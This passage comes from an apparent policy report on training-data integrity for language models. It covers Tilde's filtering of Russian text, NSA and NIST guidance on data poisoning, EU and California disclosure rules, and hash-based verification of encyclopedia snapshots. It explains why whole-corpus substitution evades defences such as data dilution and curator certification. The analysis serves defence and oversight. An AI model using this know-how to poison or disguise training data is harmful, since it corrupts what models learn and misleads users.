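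They first blocked web domains associated with propaganda and disinformation, drawing on work by regulators such as Latvia's National Electronic Mass Media Council. They still found strong anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian views in the remaining Russian text. They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds words that tend to appear together. They removed every group whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, about 5% of the Russian documents.

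A domain filter could exclude Ruwiki's own website, but it would miss copies of the same articles on an unlisted mirror. The topic filter could catch those copies, but it would also remove accurate history and independent reporting on the war, because it selects documents by subject and does not check their claims. It removes LGBT subjects as well as war and geopolitics, so a Russian-language page with medical or legal information for gay readers could be lost along with propaganda.

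Filters like these reflect the developer's judgement about which sources and subjects to trust and, in this case, a government regulator's judgement as well. There are good reasons to distrust Russian state media, but a developer in another country could use the same method to remove criticism of that country's government. If a developer used the topic filter to remove all of an encyclopedia's articles on those subjects, the result could itself be an altered edition with large omissions.

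Tilde applied the topic filter only to Russian text, so the model could still learn about the war from documents in Ukrainian, Latvian, English and other languages. It is unclear whether this filtering made the model's answers in Russian more accurate, because the main benchmarks test grammar, reading comprehension and exam knowledge, and Bergmanis and colleagues do not compare the model's political answers with those of an unfiltered version. They do name the subjects they removed, so outsiders can criticise those specific choices.

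### Official security guidance

The two main official texts on poisoned training data address parts of corpus substitution, but neither treats the replacement of a whole reference source as a separate problem. NSA and its partners cover tampering with a dataset after it arrives, as well as data that was already inaccurate when a third party supplied it. They repeat the advice from Carlini and colleagues to use hashes and to delay or randomise snapshots, and they tell developers to use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified. They also advise using authoritative sources wherever possible, which is sensible in general but does not help if the authoritative source has itself changed.

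Some of the agencies' other recommendations work better against sparse poisoning than against replacement of a whole corpus. They suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but note that this works only when the poisoned examples are few. They also suggest asking curators to certify that their datasets contain no malicious or inaccurate material, but a government that orders an encyclopedia to change its account of a war would probably be willing to certify the result.

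Maliciously replacing a whole corpus fits the definition of data poisoning in NIST's current taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). However, its examples involve inserted samples and expired web domains. The taxonomy recommends that publishers provide hashes and that downloaders check them. It also mentions filtering, but warns that poisoned data may be very difficult to find in a large corpus.

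One older filtering method in the taxonomy adds training examples one at a time and rejects those that make the model less accurate. An article with a false border would probably not lower overall accuracy enough to be rejected. A selective rewrite most closely resembles an attack that targets every example of one kind, such as all questions about one group of people. NIST describes targeted attacks as notoriously hard to defend against and cites a mathematical result on the limits of defending against those that target a whole kind of example.

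### Disclosure rules in Europe and California

The European Union requires developers to publish a summary of the text, images and other content used to train a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the rules, which are mainly meant to help people exercise legal rights such as copyright. The rules do not require developers to show that their sources are accurate.

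A developer must name a publicly available dataset only if it is larger than 3% of all the public data of the same type used for training. Smaller datasets need only a general description. Wikipedia made up 0.04% of Olmo 3's main run, so its share would have to be about 75 times larger to reach the threshold. A developer must also list the top 10% of the web domains it crawls, ranked by amount of content, or fewer if it is a small company. This list could show that a developer had crawled Grokipedia or Baidu Baike, but it would not give the date of each article. A developer that licensed an encyclopedia from its publisher would only have to disclose that it used licensed data and what type of data it was, such as text or images.

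The template does not require the exact mixture either. Developers report the total amount of text only as one of three ranges, the middle one being 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. For generated text, they name the models that produced it but don't have to list the encyclopedia articles it was based on. Two models could therefore have identical summaries even if one learned from the original Wikipedia and the other from an altered copy.

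Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that such rules do not reveal the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset. For example, the European template has developers describe how they respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content, but it does not specifically cover filters for lawful political text. A developer could therefore use a filter like Tilde's without describing it in the summary.

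Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five public summaries of training content by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. The obligation to publish these summaries had applied to new models since August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

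The AI Office can now impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. It has also opened a whistleblower channel, which an employee could use to report that a summary misdescribed the training data. But the Commission says the office will not check whether a developer used particular content, so a correctly completed summary could still conceal a substitution.

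California's training-data law, AB 2013, also requires a high-level summary. The summary may reveal where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*), but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. On 18 November 2026, xAI, which owns Grokipedia, asked a federal appeals court to overturn a judge's refusal to block enforcement against the company while its challenge to the law continues. The court had not published a decision by 28 November.

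### What outsiders could verify

Outsiders can check an encyclopedia's role in training most thoroughly when the developer releases the training data. They can compare the encyclopedia file with an official snapshot, repeat the cleaning steps, and look for changes. With a closed model, they usually have only a summary of the data and the model's answers, and they can't reliably tell from either which edition the model learned from.

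A developer could improve on this without revealing its whole mixture by publishing the name, date and hash of each reference corpus, along with the snapshot used for each generated dataset. Anyone with the official file could then confirm that the hash matched a known edition and check that edition for alterations. They would still have to trust that the developer had used the file it named, unless an independent auditor could inspect the training records and the data.
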